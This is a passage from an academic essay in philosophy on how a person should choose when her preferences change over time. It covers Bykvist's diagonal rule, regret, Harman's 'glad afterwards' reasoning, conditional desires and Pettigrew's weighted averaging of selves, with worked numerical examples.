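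Bricker responds by questioning whether the contented person would be the same man. If such a sharp change in preferences amounts to death, taking the pill is a kind of suicide, and the satisfaction that follows belongs to somebody else. He suspects that survival can come in degrees, which a full theory would have to include in the calculation. But a milder pill might leave a man's memories, projects and most of his tastes intact while making him somewhat easier to please. He would clearly survive that, and under the rule he should take it. Bykvist does not claim to have dealt with this problem, and says that his theory leaves out the creation and satisfaction of new preferences. A desire theorist who objects to such pills will need a further restriction on which preferences count.

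### Regret

The man who stays single may spend his life wishing he had married, but under the diagonal rule this wish does not affect the comparison. Dennis McKerlie thinks regret should count. In one of his examples, which Bykvist discusses, someone is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that properly expressed their best ideas. It seems this person could be worse off than someone equally satisfied who has no such regret.

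Bykvist tests the proposal on two lives that a person would rate equally from inside.

| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 5 | 2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 10 | 5 |

The diagonal rule makes the two lives equally good, since she rates each one 5 while leading it. But in life 2 she would rather be leading life 1, which she then rates 10. A simple regret-sensitive formula takes her rating of her own life and subtracts the amount by which she rates the best alternative higher. Life 1 then scores 5, and life 2 scores 5 − (10 − 5) = 0. This looks like a sensible way to break the tie.

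One of Bykvist's objections is that the formula gives too much influence to lives that nobody leads. The person in the earlier example would rate life 1 at 0 and life 2 at 20 in either life. Suppose that in life 2 she could also imagine a blissful third life, which she would rate at 100, but that in life 1 she would be indifferent to it. Life 1 then scores 0 − 20 = −20, and life 2 scores 20 − 80 = −60. The formula counts life 2, which she strongly favours, as bad for her and worse than life 1, to which she is indifferent, because in life 2 she can imagine something better, even if she could never have it.

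He also argues that the formula counts regret twice. The ratings cover whole lives, including any regrets. If we ask the person with the unwritten book to rate this career together with this regret, their answer already reflects how much worse the regret makes their life.

This is a good answer about regret as a feeling, but McKerlie also suggested that having a frustrated preference between lives is bad in itself. Bykvist points out that on the broadest version of this idea even the best life would contain frustrations, because someone leading her favourite life also prefers her second choice to her third and does not get her second choice. A narrower version counts only the absence of lives she prefers to her own, but Bykvist asks how their absence could make things worse if it causes no unwanted feelings. A desire theorist should hesitate to rely on that question, because on the desire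 theory a satisfied desire benefits a person whether or not she feels anything. Bykvist's stronger point is that missing out on something good is not the same as having something bad.

McKerlie and Bykvist disagree less than this exchange suggests. In *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'* (2007), McKerlie accepts that prudence requires a person to create the future self with higher well-being. He discusses a man who would prefer marriage whether married or single, but would hate his life if married and love it if single. Bykvist finds it obvious that the man should stay single. McKerlie suggests that this judgment might reflect a belief that preferences between lives have no weight against liking or disliking the life one leads.

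Dominance is false even if regret counts for something. In the case behind the contradiction, the simple regret formula scores life 1 at 0 and life 2 at 6 − 2 = 4, so life 2 still scores higher.

### Being glad afterwards

Most people facing a large decision imagine having made the choice and ask whether they would be glad. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, starts with a harmless example. She was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work.

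The same reasoning can go badly wrong. A fourteen-year-old is considering having a child. She knows that it would be harder to be a good mother now than later, and that a child would make it harder to get an education. She also knows that if she has the child, she will love him and be glad she did not wait. It does not follow that she should have a child now. Harman makes a parallel argument about parents who can choose a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. If they decline, they will come to love a person whose character and friendships deafness has shaped, and will be glad that they declined. Harman holds that they should choose the implant anyway, because she thinks the unique experiences of deafness do not fully make up for the ways it limits a person's possibilities. She acknowledges that this claim is controversial, but the example of the teenager does not depend on it.

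Harman accepts that a mother can later reasonably prefer that her child exists, while admitting that her own life would have gone better if she had waited. The mistake is to adopt this preference before its justification exists. That reasoning assumes a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse placed to judge then, she should have that preference now.

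A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs are always meant to be true, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But the preferences a person can reasonably have change with whom she loves and what she has become. Before she conceives, the fourteen-year-old does not love the child she might have, so love gives her no reason to prefer that he exist.

Harman considers the simpler diagnosis that the teenager will be glad either way. If she waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad she waited. This shows that the reasoning fails somewhere, since it supports two incompatible conclusions. But it might suggest only that both options are reasonable, whereas Harman thinks conceiving now would be unreasonable.

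Choosing the option a person would be most glad to have chosen does not help either. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. But if she had the child, she would find the thought of his not existing unbearable, whereas if she did not, she would be only mildly glad that she had been prudent.

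Mary's case shows why Bykvist's rule is not a version of this reasoning. Being glad of a choice means preferring what happened to the alternative, so the strength of her gladness is the difference between two ratings in the same row. Suppose that if Mary had four children, she would rate that life at 8 and a life with five at 7. If she had five, she would rate that life at 5 and the life without her youngest at −20. Her gladness would be 25 points if she had the fifth child and 1 point if she stopped at four. But the rule compares the diagonal cells, her rating of each life if she were living it, and these are 8 and 5, so it favours stopping at four. If love for the child also raised her rating of her life with five above 8, the rule would favour having him, and the objection would have to rest on what the other children would lose.

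Harman leaves open a principle for cases in which a person would have the same preference whichever option she chose. It says that she should do something if she would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not having done it. This is close to Dominance, applied to action. Harman says the principle would fail if people could reasonably be averse to the result of the right choice, and she does not decide whether they can. Bykvist's contradictory case looks like an example, since the woman would regret life 2 although it is better for her. But Bykvist requires only that her preferences be coherent, informed and autonomous, so Harman could still ask what would make it reasonable for a woman who likes her life to prefer one that would have left her indifferent.

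It is still reasonable to imagine how one will feel. Harman treats future gladness as evidence that a choice is right, though not as what makes it right. She would be glad she worked on the paper because working on it really would be better. Gladness is weaker evidence when it would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading information, from love for someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The philosopher ought to worry about the last of these. In Oxford she may be glad she is not a fiddler only because she can no longer imagine caring about polskas.

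### Experiences nobody can value in advance

All these cases assume that the person can fill in the matrix before choosing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot do this for some of their largest decisions. Her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) opens with Dracula offering the reader a single chance to become a vampire. The reader has toured castles in Romania and talked to Dracula's charming minions, who think the reader should obviously accept.

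Paul's argument combines two kinds of change. An experience transforms someone epistemically if she can learn what it is like only by having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian. People can tell you that the fruit smells like dead rats, or that you will either love or despise it, but you can't learn from them how it will taste to you or how much you will value the taste. An experience transforms someone personally if it changes her core preferences or goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, falling in love for the first time transforms someone in both ways, and Paul thinks having a child does too.

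A person can taste an unfamiliar fruit to find out whether she likes it, and her tastes will stay mostly the same. Becoming a parent, however, changes the standards by which she will judge the result, and she cannot try it first. To apply the diagonal rule, she would have to compare how she would rate her life if she had no children with how she would rate it if she became a parent. She cannot find the second rating by imagining herself as a parent.

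She may still be able to estimate how she would rate her life as a parent. Suppose that among people who were much like her before they had children, half now rate their lives at 9 and half at 3, and that she expects to rate a childless life at 5. The parents' average is 6, which slightly favours having a child, even though she does not know what being a parent is like. But she needs to ask them how good their lives seem to them, rather than whether they are glad they had children. Nearly all may say they are glad because they love their children, which is Harman's point. The vampires' enthusiasm is poor evidence for a similar reason, since becoming a vampire may produce a preference for being one, just as Bricker's pill produces a preference for slavery. Even when asked the right question, people who have been through a transformation may find it difficult to separate how good their lives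 seem from their relief at not being anyone else.

Paul would object that someone who decides from statistics is no longer deciding by what she herself cares about. Paul suggests that the person instead weigh the value of revelation, meaning discovering what the new life and preferences are like, against the value of staying as she is. She can do this without predicting whether she will enjoy being a parent or a vampire. But how much she values discovery is a present preference, so someone with little curiosity could reasonably refuse a life she would have loved.

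## Conditional preferences and whether they remove the conflict

The rules considered so far are different answers to which preferences to follow when the woman's preferences at 30 and at 70 conflict. Someone could instead deny that her preferences conflict. Perhaps at 30 she wants to be sailing at 70 only on condition that she still wants to sail then. Since she will no longer want to, the condition will not be met, and her desire at 30 cannot count against the house. If all her preferences about the future were conditional in this way, she could follow the present-preference rule at every age and never act against her later preferences.

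Parfit described such desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". One of his examples is wanting to swim when the moon rises. Someone who wants this in the afternoon usually wants it only if she will still feel like swimming in the evening. Shaw (2020) says in *Desire and Satisfaction* that almost every discussion of the topic takes its examples from appetites, such as hunger, or passing wishes, such as wanting to go out for a beer. People certainly have desires of this kind, but it is much less clear that the preferences that conflict over a lifetime are also conditional on their own persistence.

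### When a desire is cancelled

On what Shaw calls the standard view, a desire relates a person to a proposition, and it is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false. Suppose Tom wants to eat and then loses the desire. The standard view implies that his earlier desire is satisfied if he eats anyway, so as not to offend his host, and frustrated if he goes to bed without eating. In "Desires" (2008), Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued that both verdicts are wrong.

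They proposed that a desire has a condition as well as an object. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied when its object comes about and frustrated when it does not. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled, whether or not its object comes about. An unconditional desire has a condition that is trivially true, so nothing can cancel it. Richard Chappell's blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) reports their comparison with conditional bets. Someone who bets that a horse will win if the track is dry neither wins nor loses if it rains.

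At 30, the woman wants an active old age on the condition that she still wants one at 70.

| At 70 she | Way of living at 70 | Her desire at 30 is |
|---|---|---|
| still wants to sail | active | satisfied |
| still wants to sail | quiet | frustrated |
| no longer wants to sail | active | cancelled |
| no longer wants to sail | quiet | cancelled |

She will no longer want to sail, so only the bottom two rows matter, and in both her old desire is cancelled. Her desire at 70 for a quiet life is satisfied if she bought the house and frustrated if she bought the boat, so the house is better. The diagonal rule and Heathwood's concurrence requirement also imply this. But concurrence disregards her old wish to sail whether or not she meant it to be conditional, whereas on the conditional account the wish lapses because of a condition she placed on it herself. Even a defender of the present-preference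 rule can accept this result.

The account has a technical difficulty. Her desire is conditional on her still having it at 70, but that condition is part of the desire, so a full statement of the condition would have to mention the condition again. Shaw notes that McDaniel and Bradley recognise this and offer a more complicated analysis.

Shaw thinks the complication is unnecessary because "satisfied" has more than one meaning. In one sense, Tom's desire to eat is satisfied if it is true that he eats. In another, a desire is satisfied when it ends in the normal way, as eating ends hunger. If Tom eats dinner to be polite after losing his appetite, his desire is satisfied in the first sense but not the second, because eating cannot end a hunger that has already gone. The standard view concerns the first sense and the intuition concerns the second, so they do not contradict each other.

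This may well explain how people talk about hunger. However, the polite dinner does satisfy Tom's earlier desire in the sense used in the desire theory of well-being. A desire theorist who thinks the dinner does him no good still has to explain why.

### Which desires are conditional

Chappell suggests testing whether a desire is conditional by asking the person whether she wants the thing even if she will no longer feel like it when the time comes. Chappell would answer "of course not!" if asked this about an ice cream he wants to have later.

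Some unconditional desires look conditional at first. A member of Chappell's class suggested wanting tea on condition that there is sugar as an example. Chappell thinks this is a desire for tea and sugar together, which the lack of sugar frustrates. He also disagrees with McDaniel and Bradley about someone who wants Bob to be happy, but not if that requires a billion deaths. Chappell says he would still want Bob to be happy in that case, but would want even more to avoid the deaths. His desire would be outweighed rather than cancelled, and he would be sorry that Bob was not happy. In a comment under the post, Ben Bradley agreed.

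These distinctions matter when we ask the woman at 30 whether she wants to be sailing at 70 even if she dislikes it by then.

- She might say, "Of course not." Her desire is then conditional, and it does not conflict with her later one.
- She might say that she wants to be an old woman who loves sailing and still sails. Losing the taste would then frustrate her desire whether she bought the boat or the house, so she has a reason at 30 to prevent the change.
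- She might say that she would still want to sail, but cares more about letting her older self live as she likes. She will buy the house, with some regret.
- She might say that she would rather be a reluctant sailor than a contented homebody. The conflict is then as sharp as before.

Until someone asks her, she might express all four attitudes with the same words, "I want to be sailing at 70." If she honestly answers "Of course not," her +8 should not have been in the attitude matrix, because Bykvist defines it as containing only unconditional attitudes.

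Many people have never considered the question. In another post, *Theorizing about desire* (2008), Chappell discusses Harman's suggestion that a child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up may have an unconditional desire. On her view, he may not have thought it through, because he assumes he will still want to be a fireman. Chappell replies that treating the desire as conditional neatly explains why the adult is no worse off for never becoming a fireman if he has lost interest.

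But concurrence explains this just as well, and it also covers desires that are clearly unconditional. Parfit wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it, and most people would say he was no worse off for having become something else. So when an abandoned wish goes unfulfilled without harm, that is poor evidence that the wish was conditional. If Harman is right about the child, the conditional proposal describes what people would want after reflection, and some of them might then still hold the wish unconditionally.

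### Whether to keep a desire

The woman can use the proposal to decide what to do if her later tastes are fixed, but she may be able to influence them. Suppose that sailing with friends every summer would preserve her love of sailing until she was 70. She then has to compare a life in which she keeps and satisfies the desire with one in which it lapses. The comparison depends on how much value a satisfied desire has relative to a cancelled one.

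According to Chappell, the obvious option is to give satisfied desires positive value, frustrated desires negative value and cancelled desires no value. If the woman's desire to sail has a strength of 8, and the desire for a quiet life that would replace it has a strength of 6, she scores 8 by keeping the old desire and buying the boat. She scores only 6 by letting the old desire lapse and satisfying the new one, because the cancelled desire counts for 0. If the new desire had a strength of 10, she would do better to let the old one go.

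Under this scoring, the conflict over the boat and the house becomes a conflict over which tastes to cultivate, and the best tastes to cultivate are those that can be satisfied most strongly. This is equivalent to the summing theory, so it still implies that Parfit's addict should take the injection.

Counting only frustrations removes the pressure to keep a desire, because a satisfied desire and a cancelled one both score 0 and the two lives tie. But it also gives her no reason to satisfy a desire instead of getting rid of it. Shaw quotes Wittgenstein's joke against Bertrand Russell's account of desire. If whatever ends a desire is what the person wanted, then someone who loses his appetite for an apple because of a punch in the stomach must have wanted the punch. A theory that counts only frustrations implies that a painless punch would have been as good for him as the apple, though not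 that he wanted it.

If trying to satisfy a desire carries any risk of failure, getting rid of the desire scores higher. Faith, the pilot, can either take the astronaut tests or take a pill that would make her prefer her present job. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut is conditional on its own persistence and has a strength of 10, and that she has an 80 per cent chance of passing. The tests have an expected score of 0.2 × −10 = −2, while the pill scores 0. She should therefore take the pill, even though she would very probably get what she wants by taking the tests.

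The comparison with betting suggests that satisfying a conditional desire is better than cancelling it, since a gambler would rather win than have the bet called off. One commenter on Chappell's post proposed that having a conditional desire implies this preference, but that seems true of only some conditional desires. A music lover would be sorry to lose her love of music, even though she has no wish to sit through concerts if she does. A thirsty man waiting for a glass of water would not mind if his thirst went away. Both want something on condition that they go on wanting it, so the difference must come from a further preference about whether the desire should last.

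This further preference is hard to make conditional in the same way. If the music lover wanted to keep loving music only on condition that she still loved it, nothing could frustrate her wish, because the condition would fail as soon as she stopped loving music. She could instead make it conditional on still wishing that she loved music, but if she fears becoming indifferent, it will hardly reassure her that she won't mind by then. Her wish to keep loving music conflicts with the preferences she would have after losing that love.

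### Hare's conditional principle

Once the woman's desire to sail no longer applies, it gives her no reason to buy the boat, but it also gives her no reason to buy the house. To choose the house by her preferences at 30, she must already want to have a quiet life if she later comes to prefer one.

Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* that a person who fully imagines what it would be like to be in some situation and want something with a certain strength must now prefer, equally strongly, to get it if she is in that situation. Allan Gibbard called this the principle of Conditional Reflection.

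If Hare is right, the woman's preferences at 30 already include a copy of what she would want in each possible future, so she can choose sensibly even if she is unsure how her tastes will develop. Suppose that if she still loved sailing, she would rate the active old age at +8 and the quiet one at +2, and that if she did not, she would rate them at −3 and +6. With a 70 per cent chance of still loving it, the boat has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 3 = 4.7 and the house 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. The house becomes better when the chance falls below 60 per cent. This calculation again assumes a common scale for the attitudes she might have, but it does not require her to choose between two selves, because she is acting on one set of preferences, all of which she has at 30.

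Pain best supports the principle. It is hard to believe that someone could fully grasp what it would be like to be in agony and desperate for it to stop, yet not care whether it would stop if he were in that position. Hare also thought that when a person regards the imagined sufferer as himself, he is already taking on the sufferer's preferences, because calling someone "I" partly means caring about satisfying that person's desires.

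The principle is also consistent with Harman's case of the fourteen-year-old who would be glad to have had a child. It requires only that she prefer, for the situation in which she already loves her child, that he exist. She can have that preference and still firmly intend to avoid that situation.

Critics object that a person can understand a desire without endorsing it. Suppose a woman imagines having become cruel. She may grasp exactly how much she would enjoy humiliating people and still want someone to stop her if she ever became like that. Hare could reply that she has not imagined the situation fully. But if lacking the matching preference is enough to prove this, the principle is true by definition, and we can no longer learn anything from it about what clear-headed people want.

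He could also reply that she does acquire a preference for humiliating people in that situation, but that her present horror of cruelty is stronger. This is a better answer, since people often have conflicting preferences about the same thing. However, she then wants, all things considered, her cruel self not to get what it will want. Her present and later preferences therefore still conflict, and the principle has only added a weaker preference on the other side.

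Hare meant the principle to support preference utilitarianism, so he also applied it to other people's situations. The teacher would like to cycle to work, but his students would then have to wait for him. When he imagines being one of those students, he comes to prefer that the teacher take the car if he himself is that student. Rabinowicz has discussed a gap in this argument. The teacher's wish to cycle is about his actual situation, while the new preference is about a situation in which he is a student. Preferences about different situations do not conflict, so it is unclear why he should weigh them against each other.

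This gap in an argument for utilitarianism is an advantage for the woman, because she can prefer sailing if she still loves it and quiet if she does not, without weighing one preference against the other. But she needs some reason to have both preferences, and full imagination does not seem to guarantee one.

### A model of how preferences change

The decision theorist Richard Bradley has used conditional attitudes differently, to represent how a person's preferences change. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), he gives the example of choosing a wine to take to a dinner party. He prefers white to red on the supposition that his hosts are serving fish, and red to white on the supposition that they are serving meat. When he phones them and learns that they are serving fish, he should adopt the preference for white that he already had on that supposition.

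Bradley's definition of a conditional attitude bears directly on Hare's principle. A person's attitude to something given a condition is her current attitude on the supposition that the condition is true, not the attitude she will have if it comes true. At 30, the woman may suppose that she will love calm at 70 and still prefer, on that supposition, to spend her old age sailing. The −3 and +6 are predictions about her later attitudes, and the definition does not require her to adopt them now as conditional preferences.

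In the wine example, only information changes. The economist Gary Becker held that we can explain behaviour in general by assuming that people maximise expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes. Richard Bradley examined this thesis in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008), comparing models that differ in what they hold fixed.

| Model | What can change | What stays fixed |
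|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Fundamental beliefs and desires |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | None of these three |

The woman's loss of her taste for adventure is a change in a basic preference, so it requires generalised conditioning. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives the formula for a change of this kind when the person's beliefs stay the same:

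*v*′(*X*) = *v*(*X*) + Σ [*v*′(*A*ᵢ) − *v*(*A*ᵢ)] × *p*(*A*ᵢ | *X*)

Here *v* is how desirable something was before the change, and *v*′ is how desirable it is afterwards. Exactly one of the possibilities *A*ᵢ will come about, and *p*(*A*ᵢ | *X*) is the probability of each one given *X*. The value of an option changes by the sum of the changes in the value of its possible results, each weighted by the probability of that result.

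Suppose that buying the boat gives the woman a 90 per cent chance of an active old age and a 10 per cent chance of a quiet one, for instance because of illness. Before her preferences change, the boat is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 to her. Afterwards, she values the active old age at −3 instead of +8, a drop of 11, and the quiet one at +6 instead of +2, a rise of 4. The value of the boat therefore changes by 0.9 × (−11) + 0.1 × 4 = −9.5, to −2.1.

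The formula is correct only if her conditional preferences stay the same throughout, a requirement known as rigidity. For example, if she preferred a wooden boat to a steel one supposing she would be sailing in old age, she must still prefer it on that supposition after her other preferences change. She has changed her mind about how sailing compares with a quiet life, but not about what makes sailing good.

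The model describes precisely how a change in one basic preference affects a person's other preferences, but it does not settle whether she should act on the old preferences or the new ones. Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's result that generalised conditioning can represent the step from any set of beliefs and preferences to any other, provided we divide up the possibilities suitably. It can therefore represent a taste for sailing turning into a taste for calm, the reverse change, and the effect of Bricker's slavery pill. Because the model fits all of these equally well, it cannot give any of the resulting preferences more authority than the ones they replaced.

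Grüne-Yanoff argues that the model sometimes gives too little guidance even about what the new preferences should be. His example is someone who prefers Afghan restaurants to Bangladeshi ones and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and who then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She has to change something else to stay consistent, and three orders would do:

1. Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
2. Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
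3. Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

The model allows all three orders. Grüne-Yanoff would add a principle of conservatism, which says that people should not give up more of their preferences than they need to. He points out that revising preferences takes effort, that old preferences can preserve the results of reasoning a person has since forgotten, and that stable preferences support her identity and long-term plans. If we count how many pairs of restaurants change places, conservatism rules out the third order, which reverses all three pairs. The other two orders reverse two pairs each, so to choose between them she would need a further rule about which preferences to give up first.

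Conservatism protects the preferences the woman already has at 30, but only until she has better reasons to give them up, or equally good reasons and a consistent way of doing so. It also applies to her at 70, when the preference for calm will be the established one. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), separate the question of how to model preference change from the question of how to choose in light of it, and Bradley's model answers only the first.

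### Ideals

Bykvist accepts that conditional preferences remove the conflict in some cases. The man deciding whether to marry may favour marriage only on condition that he would still favour it once married. If he learns that he would not, he can stop favouring it now, since he sees no point in being married if he will dislike it. Bykvist guesses that many people view marriage this way today.

But the man may favour marriage because he believes on religious grounds that it is sacred. He thinks its value does not depend on whether he or anyone else will favour it. Learning that he would become a disillusioned husband may make him sad about the man he would become, but it gives him no reason to drop the ideal. Bykvist thinks it is characteristic of ideals not to be conditional on their own persistence. For example, he wants to be honest and healthy in the future, and he wants this even for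 a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy.

If he wanted to be honest only for as long as he wanted to be honest, becoming corrupt would end the desire, so he would have nothing to regret in advance. He would have no reason of this kind to avoid bad company or to resist sliding into small lies. Someone with that attitude would hardly count as valuing honesty. Health is a more ordinary example, and it shows that people also have unconditional desires outside religion and morality. Most people who look after their health would be alarmed to hear that in ten years they will no longer care about it.

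So the proposal best fits desires for swimming, beer and ice cream, where little is at stake and few people were tempted to give past desires any authority. It does not fit Parfit's wish to save Venice or the young Russian's wish to give his land to the peasants. The Russian signed his document so that it would still bind him if he lost his ideals. A desire conditional on its own persistence would have given him no reason to sign.

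A defender of the proposal could try a different condition. Few people want to keep their ideals whatever they learn, so the Russian might say that he wants to give the land away unless he discovers that he was wrong about justice. Good arguments or new evidence would then cancel the desire, but losing the ideal through comfort, greed or a pill would not. This seems a fair description of how thoughtful people hold their convictions, and it would let them welcome some changes of mind in advance and resist others.

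The condition removes the conflict only when the change really is a discovery. The woman who comes to prefer calm has discovered no error in her love of adventure, so if sailing were an ideal of hers, the condition would not release her from it. The Russian faces a further difficulty, because he and his later self may disagree about how to describe the change. At 25 he would call the loss of his socialism corruption, but at 45 he may call it growing wiser and sincerely believe that the condition he set in his youth releases him.

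## Weighing earlier and later selves against each other

The young Russian and his older self will never agree about which of them has gone wrong, so a compromise may seem fairer than letting either have his way. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) works out such a compromise in detail. He had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He treats a person as a group of her past, present and possible future selves, with the present self deciding for the group. He works out what the group wants by averaging what its members want.

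### The weighted average

Each self has a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly that self wants it, like the ratings in the attitude matrix. Each self also has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The value of an option *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *p*ₐ(*s*) × [*α*₁*u*₁(*a*, *s*) + *α*₂*u*₂(*a*, *s*) + … + *α*ₙ*u*ₙ(*a*, *s*)]

Here *s* is one way things might turn out, including how the person's desires develop. The bracket contains the weighted average of her selves' utilities if *s* happens, and *p*ₐ(*s*) is her current probability that *s* happens if she chooses *a*.

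Suppose the woman choosing between the boat and the house considers only her selves at 30 and 70, and is certain of all four ratings. If *α* is the weight of her self at 30, the boat is worth 8*α* − 3(1 − *α*) = 11*α* − 3, and the house is worth 2*α* + 6(1 − *α*) = 6 − 4*α*.

| Weight of her self at 30 | Boat | House |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

With equal weights, the house wins. The boat wins only if 15*α* is greater than 9, so her present self must have a weight above 0.6, more than one and a half times the weight of her self at 70.

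The figures in the last row are the same as when she had a 70 per cent chance of still loving sailing at 70, because weights enter the calculation in the same way as probabilities. Pettigrew shows that ordinary expected utility is an average over versions of the chooser who each know how things will turn out. The woman could estimate her chance of still loving sailing by talking to old sailors, but they can't tell her how much weight to give her older self.

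Pettigrew has a decision-maker use only her present self's probabilities. All her selves want their beliefs to be true, and if she is rational, her present beliefs take account of what she has learned so far. A later self therefore cannot object to her relying on her best current estimate, though it can object if she ignores what it will want.

In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer, and she currently rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate the two careers at 10 and 1. If she chooses conservation, her ratings will stay the same. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight *α* and her later self weight 1 − *α*, police work is worth 3*α* + 10(1 − *α*) and conservation is worth 5. She should therefore join the police if *α* is below 5/7, or about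 0.71. Her later rating of 1 does not affect the result, because each later self judges only the career it has. In this respect his method resembles the diagonal rule across lives, except that the present self also judges both careers.

Equal weights can favour one option over another. If the woman has a separate self for each year, weighing them all equally means counting each of her attitudes by the number of years she holds it, which favours the boat. Pettigrew could compensate by giving each early self less weight.

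### Why Pettigrew does not average rankings

Combining the selves' rankings without using numbers would be simpler, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet three conditions that look reasonable. Applied to selves, the conditions are that the combined ranking places one option above another if every self does, that no single self always gets its way, and that the combined ranking of two options depends only on how the selves rank those two.

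Pettigrew would readily give up the last condition. His more basic objection is that rankings leave out how strongly each self feels. The woman ranks the boat first at 30 and the house first at 70, whether the gap between them is 6 points at 30 and 9 at 70, or 60 points at 30 and 1 at 70. Anyone who looks only at the rankings has to treat these cases alike.

Pettigrew also declines to average the selves' overall evaluations of each option, because people can agree for incompatible reasons. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic of the president or a political drama. Maura would rate the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and she is 75 per cent confident that it is the biopic. Noni's ratings and probabilities are the reverse. Each of them expects the film to be worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, which is better than the 0 they assign to staying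 at home. But averaging their tastes gives −1 for either film, so on average they would do better at home. Pettigrew therefore averages utilities before bringing in probabilities.

This causes a problem even for a single person. In another of his examples, a man is thinking of adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. His tastes will shift as he learns more about her, but at every stage, whatever he has learned, he expects adopting her to be worth 2 and not adopting her to be worth 1. However, if the outcomes specify Sophie's temperament and his three selves have equal weights, adopting scores 0. So describing the outcomes in more detail reverses the method's answer.

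Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about. That produces a single answer, but with equal weights the answer here is not to adopt Sophie, even though all of the man's selves would choose to adopt her. Pettigrew thinks such agreement is superficial because it conceals disagreement about what would be good. His explanation works well for Maura and Noni, who can't both be right to be so confident about the film, but it is harder to accept for a man who would favour the adoption at every stage of his life.

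Pettigrew also argues for using weighted averages rather than another formula. A compromise should stay as close as possible to what each self wants, and for any set of ratings that is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self's ratings. Suppose we gave each old age the higher of the woman's two ratings, 8 for the active one and 6 for the quiet one. If we treat pairs of ratings as points on a graph, this pair is 4 units from her ratings at 30 and 11 from her ratings at 70. An average that gives her younger self a weight of 0.88 is only 1.4 units from the first and 10.3 from the second. The result depends on measuring closeness as straight-line distance, which Pettigrew defends with five further conditions. However, the argument does not determine the weights, and even allows a weight of zero for her older self, which gives the same ratings she had at 30.

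### One scale for two selves

The calculations for the woman assume that a point means the same at 30 as at 70. Pettigrew measures a single self's utility by gambles. Suppose we rate the worst life the woman can imagine −10 and the best +10. If at 30 she is indifferent between an active old age and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best life and a 10 per cent chance of the worst, her rating for an active old age is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. But the −10 and +10 are arbitrary, and a scale from 0 to 1 would fit the same gambles equally well. We could therefore double all her ratings at 70 without misrepresenting any choice she would make at that age. The boat would then win only if her younger self had a weight above 0.75, so it is of little use to debate whether 0.6 is a fair weight until we have fixed the scale.

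One obvious solution is to give each self's best outcome a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream by imagining worse and worse tortures. Each new torture would become the zero point and move the ice cream up the scale, even though he wanted it no more than before.

In another approach, John Harsanyi thought that someone who knew two people well could judge whether it would be better to be the first person in one situation or the second person in another. The woman might likewise compare being herself at 30 on a boat with being herself at 70 in a quiet house. But to do this she must identify with a self whose values she does not yet share, which L. A. Paul argues people can't do before a transformative experience.

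It would also help to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. Aneri prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and joining the police will not change that. But Pettigrew argues that a full description of any outcome includes her career as well as her ice cream, so she will value every outcome differently once her attitude to police work has changed. At most, the difference in value between having chocolate and having vanilla will stay the same.

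A constant difference fixes the size of a point but not the position of zero. The position of zero doesn't affect the woman's threshold, because she will be the same self at 70 whichever old age she chooses. Adding 10 to both her ratings at 70 leaves the threshold at 0.6. Aneri's threshold does depend on it, because her two careers would give her different later selves. If we add 3 to all the ratings she would have as a police officer, police work is worth 3*α* + 13(1 − *α*), and the threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.8.

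Pettigrew's own answer is to compare how much a preference changes over time with the differences between preferences at a single time. The woman might judge that by 70 her liking for an active old age will have fallen by as much as the gap, at 30, between her liking for an active old age and for a bedridden one. If she rates the bedridden one at −3 at 30, she will rate the active one at −3 at 70 on the same scale. A second judgement of this kind, about the quiet old age, fixes both the zero and the size of a point. She only has to judge whether two differences are equal, without measuring the absolute strength of any desire.

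This is probably the best of the proposals, but she has to make these comparisons at 30, before she knows what being 70 is like. If she made them at 70 instead, she would have to remember how much she had once wanted to sail, and she might well underestimate that if by then she found sailing tiresome.

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, raises a different doubt, which would remain even if we had a common scale. He points out that people care about which preferences they have. Paul, a struggling artist, wants both to paint and to remain someone who cares about art, and he would not want to become a banker even if he would then love banking. Voorhoeve calls preferences over combinations of situations and preferences "extended preferences". By his present extended preferences, Paul rates his life as an artist 0.8 and life as a successful banker with a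 banker's values 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate his new life 1.

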